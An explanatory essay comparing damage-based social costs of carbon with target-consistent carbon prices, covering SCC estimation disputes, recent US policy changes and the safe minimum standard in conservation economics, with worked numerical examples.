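# Target-consistent carbon prices and safe minimum standards compared with damage-based social costs

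## Two ways to put a price on a harm

A damage-based carbon price is an estimate, in money, of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). A target-consistent carbon price is the price per tonne that keeps emissions within a limit already chosen. Governments have used both, because they need a figure to tax emissions and to decide whether a new road or an insulation scheme is worth its cost. Strictly, a carbon price is what emitters pay, through a tax or a permit market, while the figure officials use in an appraisal is a carbon value, which nobody pays. The practice of fixing the limit first predates climate policy. Conservation economists have long discussed the safe minimum standard, a rule to keep a resource above the level where its loss becomes irreversible, unless the cost to society of doing so is unacceptably large.

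The damage-based price and the target-consistent price are equal under textbook conditions but can differ widely under the conditions governments face. Some simple arithmetic with invented figures can show why.

### The damage side

Banzhaf (2020), in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, roughly defines an externality as an effect on third parties who have no part in a transaction or decision. Factory smoke is an old example. In *The Economics of Welfare* (fourth edition, 1932), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou wrote of the "heavy uncharged loss" that smoke inflicts on large towns through damage to buildings and vegetables, extra laundry and extra artificial light. A factory and its customers have no reason to count their neighbours' losses when they agree on a price. Pigou noted that the state could correct such omissions if it chose, and that the most obvious means were "bounties and taxes".

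Modern textbooks turn this into a rule that each unit of pollution should be taxed at its marginal damage, meaning the harm that one more unit does. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, though the label is newer than the idea, and Banzhaf dates its adoption to around 1970. Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, argue that Pigou analysed such taxes, with many qualifications, but never advocated them as a general policy. For CO2, the marginal damage is called the social cost of carbon (SCC). It is the present value, or worth in today's money, of all the future damage that one more tonne causes. Economists estimate it with computer models that link the economy to the climate.

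The rule is hard to apply because the tax must match the damage that pollution would do after the right controls are in place. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, imagine a factory where each extra unit of output now does 50 cents' worth of damage but would do only 20 cents' worth with the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would force cuts that cost more than they are worth. The regulator therefore has to know the damage under conditions that don't yet exist, which is even harder than measuring the damage today.

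### The cost side

The other half of the calculation is the marginal abatement cost (MAC), the cost of cutting one more tonne given the cuts already made. The MAC curve plots this cost against the amount cut, and it normally rises because emitters use up the cheap measures first. *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), guidance from Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), treats the curve as a supply curve for emission cuts, in which a higher price leads to more cuts.

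If a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and its marginal abatement cost (MAC) rises from zero by £2 a tonne with each million tonnes cut, the first tonne costs almost nothing to cut. The next tonne costs £20 after 10 million tonnes of cuts and £100 after 50 million, and the last tonne costs £200. Adding up the cost of every tonne gives a total of £0.9 billion for a cut of 30 million tonnes and £2.5 billion for a cut of 50 million.

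Suppose each tonne does £60 of damage, however many tonnes the country emits, and the government taxes emissions at £60 a tonne. A firm that can cut a tonne for £40 does so and saves £20, while a firm that would have to spend £80 pays the tax instead. Firms cut 30 million tonnes in total. This avoids £1.8 billion of damage at a cost of £0.9 billion, and the net gain of £0.9 billion is the largest possible. Cutting 50 million tonnes would avoid £3 billion of damage but cost £2.5 billion, a net gain of only £0.5 billion.

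This is cost-benefit analysis, which chooses the goal and the effort together by weighing costs against benefits, both valued in money. The two curves determine the figure of 30 million tonnes, which nobody set in advance.

Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the goal as given and finds the cheapest way to reach it. Suppose parliament has set a target of cutting 50 million tonnes. The price needed to meet it is £100, because at any lower price some firms would pay rather than make the last of the cuts. DECC uses this method. Its officials work out how much abatement the target requires, read the cost of the last tonne off the abatement cost curve, and call the result the target-consistent value. They do not use the £60 of damage in this calculation.

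The £100 is also the shadow price of the limit, the amount by which total cost would fall if the limit were one tonne looser. If parliament required cuts of 49 million tonnes instead of 50 million, total cost would fall from £2,500 million to £2,401 million. That saves £99 for each tonne that no longer has to be cut, and the saving per tonne approaches £100 as the change in the limit gets smaller.

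Baumol and Oates proposed this procedure in 1971 because they doubted that anyone could calculate marginal damage for the many polluting activities in a modern economy. Their regulator picks a standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, and raises a uniform tax until the river meets it. They admitted that the standard would be "somewhat arbitrary", but proved that the tax reaches it at the lowest possible cost. If Factory A can cut sulphur for a tenth of what Factory B pays, ordering each to halve its emissions wastes money. Under a uniform tax, each factory cuts until its next tonne would cost as much as the tax, and shifting cuts from one factory to the other then saves nothing. The proof holds for monopolists as well as competitive firms, so long as they minimise their costs and cannot influence the prices of what they buy. In one case that Baumol and Oates cite, uniform charges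 would have met a water-quality target for about half the cost of direct controls.

A few years earlier, John Dales had proposed a similar approach that used a fixed number of tradable pollution permits instead of a tax. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency without Optimality*, finds that the inventors of both schemes distrusted economists' ability to price damage, and so left the choice of how much pollution to allow to politics. Dales thought that "economists cannot be of any significant help in making this decision".

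### When the two prices agree

In the textbook example, damage is again £60 a tonne, and the government issues tradable permits for 70 million tonnes. Firms that can cut emissions for less than the permit price do so and sell their spare permits to firms that cannot. The price settles at the cost of the last tonne cut, which is £60. Marginal damage, marginal abatement cost and the permit price are then equal, so an official who needs a carbon value can use any of them.

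According to DECC, this requires an emissions goal set exactly where abatement cost meets damage, and a single trading scheme, capped at that goal, that covers all emissions everywhere. DECC gives three reasons why neither condition holds for carbon.

Damage is much more uncertain than abatement cost. Dietz and Fankhauser (2009), in *Environmental prices, uncertainty and learning*, use a survey of 47 published studies in which estimates of the SCC ran from about minus $2 to $654 a tonne of CO2, with a mean of about $35. For the cost of meeting one ambitious climate target, they found a range of $0 to $68, about a tenth as wide. They explain that abatement models mostly cover technologies already on sale at known prices, whereas there is little evidence on what a changed climate would do to an economy. The comparison is rough, because they got the $68 by discounting a 2030 figure back to the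 present at 4% a year, and models that share a list of technologies may match each other more closely than they match future costs. Still, the tenfold gap is large enough that the conclusion could survive considerable error in either range.

There is no worldwide permit market either. The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which together cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. The permit price in a partial market depends on the cap its makers chose. In the worked example, a lax cap that required only 10 million tonnes of cuts would produce a price of £20, whether a tonne did £60 of damage or £600. Dietz and Fankhauser point to the voluntary Chicago exchange of the 2000s, where permits sold for $2 to $5 because participants were reluctant to accept strict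 targets. Prices can also vary within a country. They quote estimates for British policies of the time that range from about £4 a tonne, for a tax on coal burned by industry, to about £84, for a rule that required electricity suppliers to buy renewable power. Some of that variation is defensible, since policies often have aims besides cutting carbon.

Another problem is that governments negotiate their targets. DECC lists ethical considerations and international "burden sharing" among the things that decide how much each country cuts. If two countries both have the MAC curve from the example, and one agrees to cut 50 million tonnes and the other 20 million, their target-consistent prices are £100 and £40. Greenhouse gases mix evenly in the atmosphere, so a tonne from either country does the same damage, and at least one of those prices must misstate it. If the two could trade permits freely,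 each would cut 35 million tonnes at a common price of £70, and their combined cost would fall from £2.9 billion to £2.45 billion. How they had divided the total cut would then determine which country paid the other, but would not affect the price. Even so, £70 would match the damage only by chance, because the total of 70 million tonnes was negotiated.

### How each price goes wrong

When the two methods give different prices, an official has to choose between them, and the choice depends largely on which mistakes are easier to accept. The table shows the example under different assumptions.

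| Assumption | Damage-based price | Cut that this price brings | Price that meets the 50-million-tonne target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of £60, abatement cost as first stated | £60 | 30 million tonnes | £100 |
| Damage estimate falls to £20 | £20 | 10 million tonnes | £100 |
| Damage estimate rises to £200 | £200 | 100 million tonnes | £100 |
| Damage of £60, abatement costs half as much again | £60 | 20 million tonnes | £150 |

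If credible damage estimates run from £20 to £200, the damage-based method recommends anything from a modest cut to ending all emissions. A government that followed it faithfully would rewrite its policy each time modellers revised their estimates. The target-consistent price would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on damage estimates. It does depend on abatement costs. If cutting emissions turns out to be 50% more expensive than expected, the target-consistent price rises from £100 to £150, and the cost of meeting the target rises from £2.5 billion to £3.75 billion. The damage-based price stays at £60, but the emissions cut shrinks from 30 million tonnes to 20 million.

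Estimates of climate damage vary much more widely than estimates of abatement cost, which seems to favor basing the carbon price on a target. Dietz and Fankhauser draw that conclusion for the pricing step, and they add that errors about cost can be discovered sooner. Baumol and Oates had made the same point about rivers. If the first tax fails to clean the water, the authority raises it, and experience soon shows what level works. No comparable test exists for the damage from CO2, which stays in the air for centuries. Changing the tax does impose costs on firms that built their plants around the earlier rate.

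A steady price can still be badly wrong. If the true damage is £20 a tonne, the country spends £2.5 billion a year to avoid £1 billion of damage. If the true damage is £200, the country stops cutting at 50 million tonnes even though the other 50 million were all worth cutting too. The target-consistent price is £100 in both cases, because the method moves the uncertainty about damage into the target, where it no longer shows in the price.

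The price also cannot be used to check the target, which DECC says "would be circular". If each tonne is valued at £100, a cut of 50 million tonnes looks exactly right, because cutting the last tonne costs £100. Had parliament chosen 70 million tonnes, both the price and the cost of cutting the last tonne would have been £140, and that target would have looked right too.

Baumol and Oates knew that a standard could fall short of the optimum, so they wanted regulators to use standards only where pollution plainly did serious harm and large reductions were affordable. In such cases even a crude limit would be an improvement, and they thought that rejecting it for not being optimal was "a kind of perverse perfectionism". This is a sensible reason to set some limit, but a much weaker reason to choose 50 million tonnes over 40 million or 60 million.

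To interpret a target-consistent price of £100, a reader still needs to know who chose the target and why. Ministers may have believed that the last tonne did £100 of damage. They may have accepted the £60 estimate but thought it left out a small chance of catastrophe, or 50 million tonnes may simply have been what other governments would accept. DECC reserved damage estimates for setting targets, alongside scientific evidence and political judgement. If the two prices diverged enough to cast doubt on the target, it wanted governments to reconsider the target rather than change the valuation method. Damage estimates therefore still matter a great deal under this approach, as do disputes about how much weight they deserve.

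## The social cost of carbon and why its value is disputed

To estimate the SCC, economists use a model of the world called an integrated assessment model (IAM). They run it twice, once with a projected path of emissions and once with the same path plus a pulse of extra CO2 in a single year. They then calculate the difference in damage for each year, discount the differences back to the year of the pulse, and divide their sum by the number of tonnes in the pulse.

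The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates the social cost of carbon in four stages. It starts with projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300, then uses a simple climate model to estimate the resulting temperatures. It then uses damage functions to estimate the damage in money from those temperatures, and discounts it to a present value. To capture uncertainty, it uses thousands of simulations with different inputs. Its central estimate for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 is $190.

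A much cruder calculation shows how the SCC depends on the discount rate and the growth of damage. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by about half a trillionth of a degree Celsius, and the warming lasts for centuries. Suppose that the world produces $100 trillion of output a year and that T degrees of warming destroy 0.5% × T² of it. At 2 degrees the world loses 2% of its output, and slight further warming adds yearly losses at a rate of $2 trillion per degree. A tonne of CO2 therefore causes about $1 of damage a year. If that damage stayed constant forever, the SCC would be $50 at a discount rate of 2% and $33 at 3%. If it grew by 1% a year along with the economy, the SCC would be $100 at 2% and $50 at 3%.

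The social cost is also higher for tonnes emitted later, because they add to warming in a richer and hotter world. EPA's central estimate rises from $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020 to $230 for 2030 and $310 for 2050.

### The discount rate

The present value of $1,000 of damage that happens 100 years from now is $1,000 divided by (1 + r)^100, where r is the yearly discount rate. The damage is the same in every row of this table.

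| Discount rate | Present value of $1,000 in 100 years | Where US officials used the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 | EPA's 2023 report |
| 2% | $138 | EPA's 2023 report (central rate) |
| 2.5% | $85 | 2010 estimates and EPA's 2023 report |
| 3% | $52 | 2010 estimates, and analyses from 2017 to 2020 |
| 5% | $8 | 2010 estimates |
| 7% | $1 | Analyses from 2017 to 2020 |

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raises the present value of a loss ten years away by about 10%, but it multiplies the present value of a loss a century away by more than 2.6.

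Economists usually calculate the discount rate with a formula Frank Ramsey published in 1928, r = ρ + ηg. ρ is the rate at which people discount future well-being merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With ρ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 1.5%, the discount rate is 2%. Raising ρ to 1.5% makes it 3%.

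Some philosophers and economists hold that ρ should be close to zero, since a death in 2126 is as bad as a death today. Others want the discount rate to match market interest rates, because a government that accepts a lower return on climate policy could do more for future generations by investing elsewhere. EPA started from market rates. *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, from the Washington institute Resources for the Future, defended the move from 3% to 2% partly on the ground that market rates had fallen since officials calculated the 3% figure in 2003.

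EPA also let its discount rates fall over time, because nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the $1,000 is worth either $370 or $8 today, with an average of $189. A constant rate of about 1.7% gives the same average value, and that is well below the 3% midpoint.

Discounting is only part of the dispute. Tol (2024), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, pooled decades of published estimates and found that adding one percentage point to ρ lowers the SCC by about $31 a tonne of CO2, more than half of the average estimate. But in his basic regression, ρ, η and the year of publication together explain only about a tenth of the variation between estimates.

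### The damage function

A damage function gives the world's loss at each level of warming. EPA averaged the results of three. The Climate Impact Lab, a group of American universities and research organisations, built one that divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions and estimates damage to health, energy use, labour, farming and coasts. Resources for the Future built another, which covers four of those categories. The third is based on a pooled analysis of earlier damage studies.

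To estimate deaths, the Lab collected death records from 40 countries, which hold 38% of the world's population, and measured how mortality changed in years that were unusually hot or cold for each place. It also compared hot places with cool ones, and rich with poor, to see how far people adapt. It then projected the results onto the rest of the world and the coming centuries. EPA valued a death in the United States at about $10 million and scaled the figure elsewhere in proportion to income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for about $1 million. Estimates of the SCC therefore include an ethical judgment about the value of a life in a poor country.

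The larger difficulty is that records from the past century contain no years in which the whole planet was 4 degrees warmer, so modellers have to extrapolate by choosing a shape for the damage curve. In the crude example above, the exponent on T was 2. The table compares three exponents, and I've scaled each curve to give the same 2% loss at 2 degrees.

| Exponent on warming | Output lost at 4 degrees | Yearly cost of one extra tonne at 2 degrees | Yearly cost of one extra tonne at 4 degrees |
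|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 8% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | 16% | $1.50 | $6.00 |

These curves all give the same total loss at 2 degrees, but at 4 degrees the highest cost per tonne is twelve times the lowest. The published estimates show a weaker pattern. Tol found that studies with linear damage functions report an SCC about $57 lower than studies with unusual or undefined functions, while studies with one common quadratic form report an SCC about $18 lower. The differences among the popular functions were not statistically significant. The studies also differ in many other ways, which makes the effect of the exponent hard to isolate.

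EPA's staff listed many effects that their damage functions leave out, including most effects of changing rainfall, extreme weather, infectious disease, ocean acidification, lost species, war and migration. The functions also omit tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate or of society might change abruptly. The estimates count every omitted harm as zero. In a study that EPA cites, updating only the value of lost species in one older model raised the SCC by about 20%. For coastal damage, the modellers assumed that people foresee sea-level rise perfectly and always choose the cheapest defence. Some omissions make the estimates too high, but EPA concluded that its figures were probably too low overall.

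### Catastrophe

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the small chance of a disaster could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

1. Nobody knows the true value of some number that governs how bad climate change could be, such as the warming that follows a doubling of CO2. Nobody knows how widely its possible values are spread, either.
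2. The evidence is limited. Anyone who estimates the spread from limited data has to allow for a true spread larger than the data suggest. This produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of an extreme value falls only slowly as the value gets more extreme.
3. Existing knowledge puts no firm ceiling on the damage, so a sufficiently extreme value would push human consumption close to zero.
4. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In the standard formula, each halving of consumption multiplies its worth by a fixed amount, say four, so its worth has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.

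If these conditions hold, one extra unit of consumption that is certain to reach people in the future has infinite expected value. Society should then give up almost anything today to provide it, and cost-benefit analysis gives no finite answer. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

The expected loss is infinite if the harm from ever worse disasters rises faster than their probability falls. In an endless series of such disasters, each might be half as likely as the last. If each is also one and a half times as harmful as the last, it adds less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is three times as harmful, it adds more, and the total grows without limit.

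William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the IAM known as DICE, replied that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions concerning the structure of uncertainty and risk aversion" (Nordhaus 2010). The expected loss is finite if the probabilities in the tail fall somewhat faster, or if the value of an extra dollar stops rising once consumption falls to some floor. The fourth premise also has strange consequences outside climate policy. A society that accepted it would pay almost any price to slightly reduce the chance of an asteroid strike that left people with nothing, and no society does this.

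Weitzman did not insist on a literal infinity, but argued that removing it requires a floor or cut-off that the data can't settle, and that the answer then depends on that choice. Restating the argument, Weitzman (2011) described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details. Nordhaus was right that the theorem does not rule out cost-benefit analysis. But Weitzman's weaker claim still holds, because EPA's figures still omit tipping points, the most obvious route to catastrophe. An earlier federal working group made a rough allowance for the tail in 2010 by publishing the 95th percentile of its estimates alongside the averages.

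### False precision

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that the discount rate in these models is arbitrary, that the damage functions have almost no basis in theory or data, and that the models are no help in assessing catastrophic outcomes, which matter most. In his view, a precise-looking SCC gives the impression of knowledge that nobody has. The Climate Impact Lab's work partly answers his complaint about the lack of data at temperatures close to those people have already experienced, but it does much less to answer it for a world 4 or 5 degrees warmer.

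The usual reply is that a government can't avoid valuing carbon. If it rejects a rule that would cut emissions for $40 a tonne, and the rule has no other benefits, it has acted as though a tonne does less than $40 of damage. In 2008 a US federal appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Transportation Department, which had left the benefit of lower CO2 emissions out of its analysis because estimates varied widely. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

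The value implied by a decision is not evidence of how much damage a tonne of emissions does. Instead of using an SCC, an agency could report the tonnes a rule would cut, state how much damage each tonne would have to do to justify the rule, and leave the judgement to ministers or voters. That is a respectable alternative, provided that the tonnes are not overlooked when someone adds up the costs and benefits. After his criticism, Pindyck surveyed experts about the likely damage and used their answers to calculate an SCC.

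### Current estimates

The table gives some prominent estimates. They are in dollars of different years, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of CO2 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 2017–2020 | 1 to 7 | Damage within the US only, discount rates of 3% and 7% |
| US government, 2021 | 51 | Worldwide damage, 3% |
| Mean of the published literature | 56 | Mixed |
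| EPA, 2023 | 120 to 340, central value 190 | Worldwide damage, newer damage studies, 1.5% to 2.5% |
| Bilal and Känzig's published paper | more than 1,200 | Damage estimated from swings in global temperature |

The government figures before EPA's come from Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). The literature mean comes from Tol, who reports it as $207 per tonne of carbon, or about $56 per tonne of CO2 (a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2). The most common estimates are much lower, at roughly $7 to $14 per tonne of CO2, but a long tail of high estimates raises the average. Tol concludes that publication and citation bias have exaggerated the social cost of carbon. His evidence is mixed. Some journals publish higher estimates, but he found little sign that editors or referees select papers for their results or assumptions.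 His own papers also tend to report lower figures than the rest of the literature.

The highest estimate in the table depends on a different way of measuring damage. Earlier studies compared countries. If one had an unusually hot year and its neighbour did not, economists attributed the difference in their growth to heat. This method misses any harm that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, instead used natural swings in global temperature, which track extreme weather more closely. They found that 1 degree of warming lowers world GDP by more than 20% in the long run. Using this estimate in a standard growth model, they put the SCC above $1,200.

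This method has few data points because the world has only one global temperature each year, and it is hard to separate the effect of a hot year from that of a world recession that happened to follow it. The estimates have also changed between drafts. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Lazarus's (2024) discussion slides on the first version, gave an SCC of $1,056. In November 2024 Bilal and Känzig reported a GDP loss of 12% and an SCC of $1,367. The estimated GDP loss has since grown by well over half, while the SCC has stayed roughly the same. In Tol's survey, studies in which warming slows economic growth, instead of reducing each year's output, also report a higher SCC, by about $72 on average. EPA's 2023 figures leave out any lasting effect on growth.

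Other critics argue that the SCC should be lower. In *Social Cost of Carbon*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Gae and Dayaratna (2025) reran the Climate Impact Lab's model with assumptions they considered more reasonable and found a much lower SCC, possibly below zero. A negative SCC would mean that an extra tonne of emissions does more good than harm. Only 1.6% of the estimates in Tol's survey are negative.

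### The US government's withdrawal

US agencies have mainly used the SCC to value the emissions cuts that their rules would bring, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the working group behind the official estimates and withdrew its documents. That May, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that occasions to put a money value on emissions would be "few to none". It said the uncertainties were too great and that such figures "would simply mislead the American public". Where a statute requires a figure, agencies are to follow guidance from 2003, whose default discount rates are 3% and 7%.

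When Britain dropped its own damage-based figure, Defra's Shadow Price of Carbon, in 2009, it adopted a target-consistent value instead. The US government did not replace its figure. In February 2026 EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion between 2027 and 2055 and gives no climate cost to set against them. The agency reasoned that the repeal would change global temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates, though it did forecast what cars would cost over the same three decades. The same could be said of the temperature effect of almost any single policy, since each is small next to the world's emissions, but many small changes add up.

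Linn and McCormack, in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* series, recalculated the effect of the repeal for cars and other light vehicles. They included climate damage and directly estimated the effect on car buyers, whereas EPA had counted only the first 2.5 years of fuel savings. They found a net loss to society of at least $700 billion through 2050. In September 2026 EPA also repealed most of its greenhouse gas standards for power plants and estimated that this would save $160 billion, according to GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. Researchers at Resources for the Future estimated that the two repeals' combined lost climate and health benefits are more than five times the cost savings. About $780 billion of those lost benefits comes from the harm done by dirtier air, which an SCC does not measure.

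Whether the vehicle standards were worth keeping is a question about damage, and analysts can't answer it with a price derived from a target without the circularity that DECC described. EPA similarly warned in 2023 that the cost of meeting a target is "not an alternative way to value damages". With an SCC, an analyst can compare the cost of cutting the last tonne with the harm it would do, and can run the same models to look for the level of warming with the lowest total cost. Some economists think the estimates vary too widely for this and want a target-based price to replace the SCC.

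The choice of estimate matters more for some decisions than for others. A rule that cuts emissions for $30 a tonne passes a cost-benefit test at $51, $56, $190 or $1,200, and fails only on the figures from 2017 to 2020. A rule that costs $100 a tonne passes on EPA's 2023 figures but fails at $51. An official who supports the $100 rule on climate grounds alone therefore has to defend something like EPA's discount rate or its damage functions, and critics know to attack those assumptions.

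## The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists can usually estimate the cost of protecting a species or a stretch of soil, but they have very little idea what losing it would cost, since the people harmed might not be born for a century and might have needs that nobody can yet foresee. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist at the University of California, addressed this problem in *Resource Conservation* (1952). He proposed that governments should first make sure that certain resources never fall too low to recover, and only then look for the most profitable way to use them.

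The idea of a safe minimum standard drew partly on German farming. *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997) describes Ciriacy-Wantrup's boyhood summers on his grandfather's farm in Germany, where farmers saw caring for the soil as part of good management. American settlers, by contrast, had so much land that wearing out the soil made economic sense.

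### The critical zone

Ciriacy-Wantrup was writing about renewable resources, such as soil, groundwater, forests and wild animals, which can recover from heavy use up to a point. If hunters leave too few breeding animals, or farmers clear too much of the habitat, the population may keep shrinking even after the hunting and clearing stop. He called the range close to that point the critical zone, and his standard is to stay out of it. Suppose biologists believe that a herd will collapse if it falls below some number between 200 and 400. The safe minimum standard is 400, because nobody knows where in the range the collapse begins, whereas a planner who used the middle of the range would let the herd shrink to 300.

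Ciriacy-Wantrup mostly used "irreversible" to mean too expensive to reverse. Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, stress that he made this depend on technology, on what people want and on social institutions. A polluted aquifer therefore counts as lost if cleaning it would cost more than the water is worth, even if engineers know how to do it. A cheaper cleaning method would change which aquifers count as lost, and so would a drought that made water more valuable. Seidl and Tisdell criticize later writers for treating the threshold as a number that scientists could calculate and a planner could safely approach.

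Ciriacy-Wantrup thought it more practical to set the standard by prescribing ways of using a resource, or conditions to maintain, than by fixing a single rate of use for each one. In a 1961 paper on water he proposed keeping enough dissolved oxygen in rivers for fish to thrive. One advantage of this "fishy" standard, as he called it, was that nobody had to put a money value on clean water. Baumol and Oates recommended the same kind of river standard ten years later, for much the same reason. Ciriacy-Wantrup also wanted governments to meet each standard at the lowest total cost, which makes his method a form of cost-effectiveness analysis.

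He expected that cost to be small in most cases. A species can survive as a small population on a small part of its habitat, and changes in farming methods or land use are often cheap if they start early. But the possible loss had no obvious limit, because each extinction leaves later generations with fewer plants and animals to draw on. Paying a little to avoid a loss of unknown size is like insuring a house. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the cost is still small. Most conservation problems in the 1950s were local, and protecting a resource from worldwide pressures may cost far more.

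### A game against nature

Richard Bishop, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the standard the form most economists know. *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop 1977) used the California condor as an example. About 50 condors were left, and their last major nesting area lay on land that looked promising for oil and gas. Drilling there would almost certainly have wiped them out. The condor had no obvious practical use, but neither did the horseshoe crab when some American states paid bounties for killing it, and medical researchers later used the crab to detect bacterial toxins.

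Following Ciriacy-Wantrup, Bishop treated such a decision as a game against nature, in which society chooses without knowing how the facts will turn out or how probable each outcome is. Under the minimax rule, society takes the choice whose worst possible loss is smaller.

Suppose a wild plant is the only source of a cure for a disease that may break out. Preserving the plant costs 5, and an outbreak without a cure costs 100.

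| Choice | Loss if the disease breaks out | Loss if it never does | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Let it die out | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The worst loss is 5 with preservation and 100 without it, so the minimax rule favours preservation. It would still do so if preservation cost 99. Bishop objected that a society following the rule would spend $299,999,999 to avoid a possible loss of $300 million, however unlikely the loss. He also pointed out that the game assumes people know the size of every possible loss. For an unstudied species, they don't know what the possible losses are, let alone how large.

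Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, undermined Bishop's own earlier argument by showing that a second game describes the problem equally well. The first game assumes that a plant contains a cure for a disease that may never come, while the second assumes that the disease will come but that the plant may not contain a cure.

| Choice | Loss if the plant holds the cure | Loss if it does not | Worst loss |
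|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Let it die out | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the plant is useless, a society that preserved it suffers the disease and has also paid for preservation. The worst loss is therefore 105 with preservation and 100 without, and the minimax rule now favours extinction. Real decisions about species involve both kinds of uncertainty, so a planner could get either answer by choosing which kind to model. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard "cannot be motivated by game theory".

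Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, tried to rescue the safe minimum standard with a different rule, based on regret, which is the gap between the loss people suffer and the smallest loss they could have had if they had known the facts. In the second game, someone who preserves a useless plant loses 105 but could have lost 100, a regret of 5. Someone who lets the plant die out and then learns that it held the cure loses 100 but could have lost 5, a regret of 95. The regrets in the first game are the same.

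| Choice | Regret if the plant proves to be needed | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Let it die out | 95 | 0 | 95 |

A planner who minimises the largest regret preserves the plant in both games. The second game adds 100 to both losses in the second column of the loss table, because the disease does its harm whatever society chose, and this leaves the regrets unchanged. The mathematician John Milnor had proposed that adding the same amount to the loss from every choice should not change a sensible decision. The regret rule meets this condition, but the minimax rule does not. This is a good answer to Ready and Bishop's objection, since a cost that nobody can avoid is a poor reason to let a species go extinct.

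However, the regret rule supports preservation only up to a cost of 50. At a cost of 60, the largest regret is 60 from preserving and 40 from not preserving. A planner who assumed even odds that the plant would be needed would also stop at 50, so the rule is much less cautious than it sounds. Palmini accepts that the standard under this rule depends on how much development society gives up.

The rule can also reverse its ranking of two options when a third is added, even if it rejects the third. Suppose that in the first game a developer proposes a bigger scheme, which gains 100 if the plant is never needed and loses 300 if it is. The largest regret from preserving the plant rises from 5 to 105, because society pays 5 and forgoes a gain of 100 if the plant is never needed. The largest regret from the original development rises only to 100, and the bigger scheme's is 295. The planner therefore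 rejects the bigger scheme but now chooses the original development and lets the plant die out.

All of these calculations assume the figure of 100, but nobody knows the true value. They also leave out probabilities, which most economists would include. If the chance that the plant will be needed is above 5%, preserving it for 5 is worthwhile on average in both games, but that chance is hard to estimate. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott consider a dam that may make a river too cold for a fish to spawn, although new spawning grounds may also form downstream. With no evidence either way, the usual advice is to treat every outcome as equally likely. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is one half. If an analyst counts survival in the old grounds and survival in the new ones separately, it is one third,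 even though the river is the same.

Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz studied how a rational person should choose with no information about probabilities. On their assumptions, such a person considers only the best and worst outcomes of each choice. It is then rational to go by the worst outcome, as the minimax rule requires, but equally rational to go by the best. Bishop and Scott rightly use this result to answer critics who call the minimax rule irrational, but it gives no reason to prefer caution to optimism.

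Game theory is therefore a weak foundation for the standard, but there are others. One is fairness. American courts expect trustees to take fewer risks with other people's money than they might with their own, and to put the safety of the capital first. Bishop and Scott argue that if the present generation holds the earth's resources in trust for later ones, it should do the same. Another foundation comes from ordinary economic models. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, modelled a river that supplies irrigation water and also supports a species that dies out below some water level. If the planner knows that level and extinction is costly enough, the most profitable policy can be to draw the river down to it and stop. If the level is uncertain, there is a range of water levels at which the best policy is to stay put, since any further drop might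 cause extinction. Margolis and Naevdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, worked out when the standard is the best policy on normal economic criteria and when a planner can dismiss it, and found that the test needs only limited information about risks and damage.

### How large is unacceptable?

To curb the excesses of the minimax rule, Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, called for avoiding extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large". Similarly, people usually insure a house when the premium is low but may go without insurance when it is very high. Bishop did not say how large a cost would be unacceptable. He thought this was a question of how to share burdens between generations, which economists could inform but had no special authority to answer.

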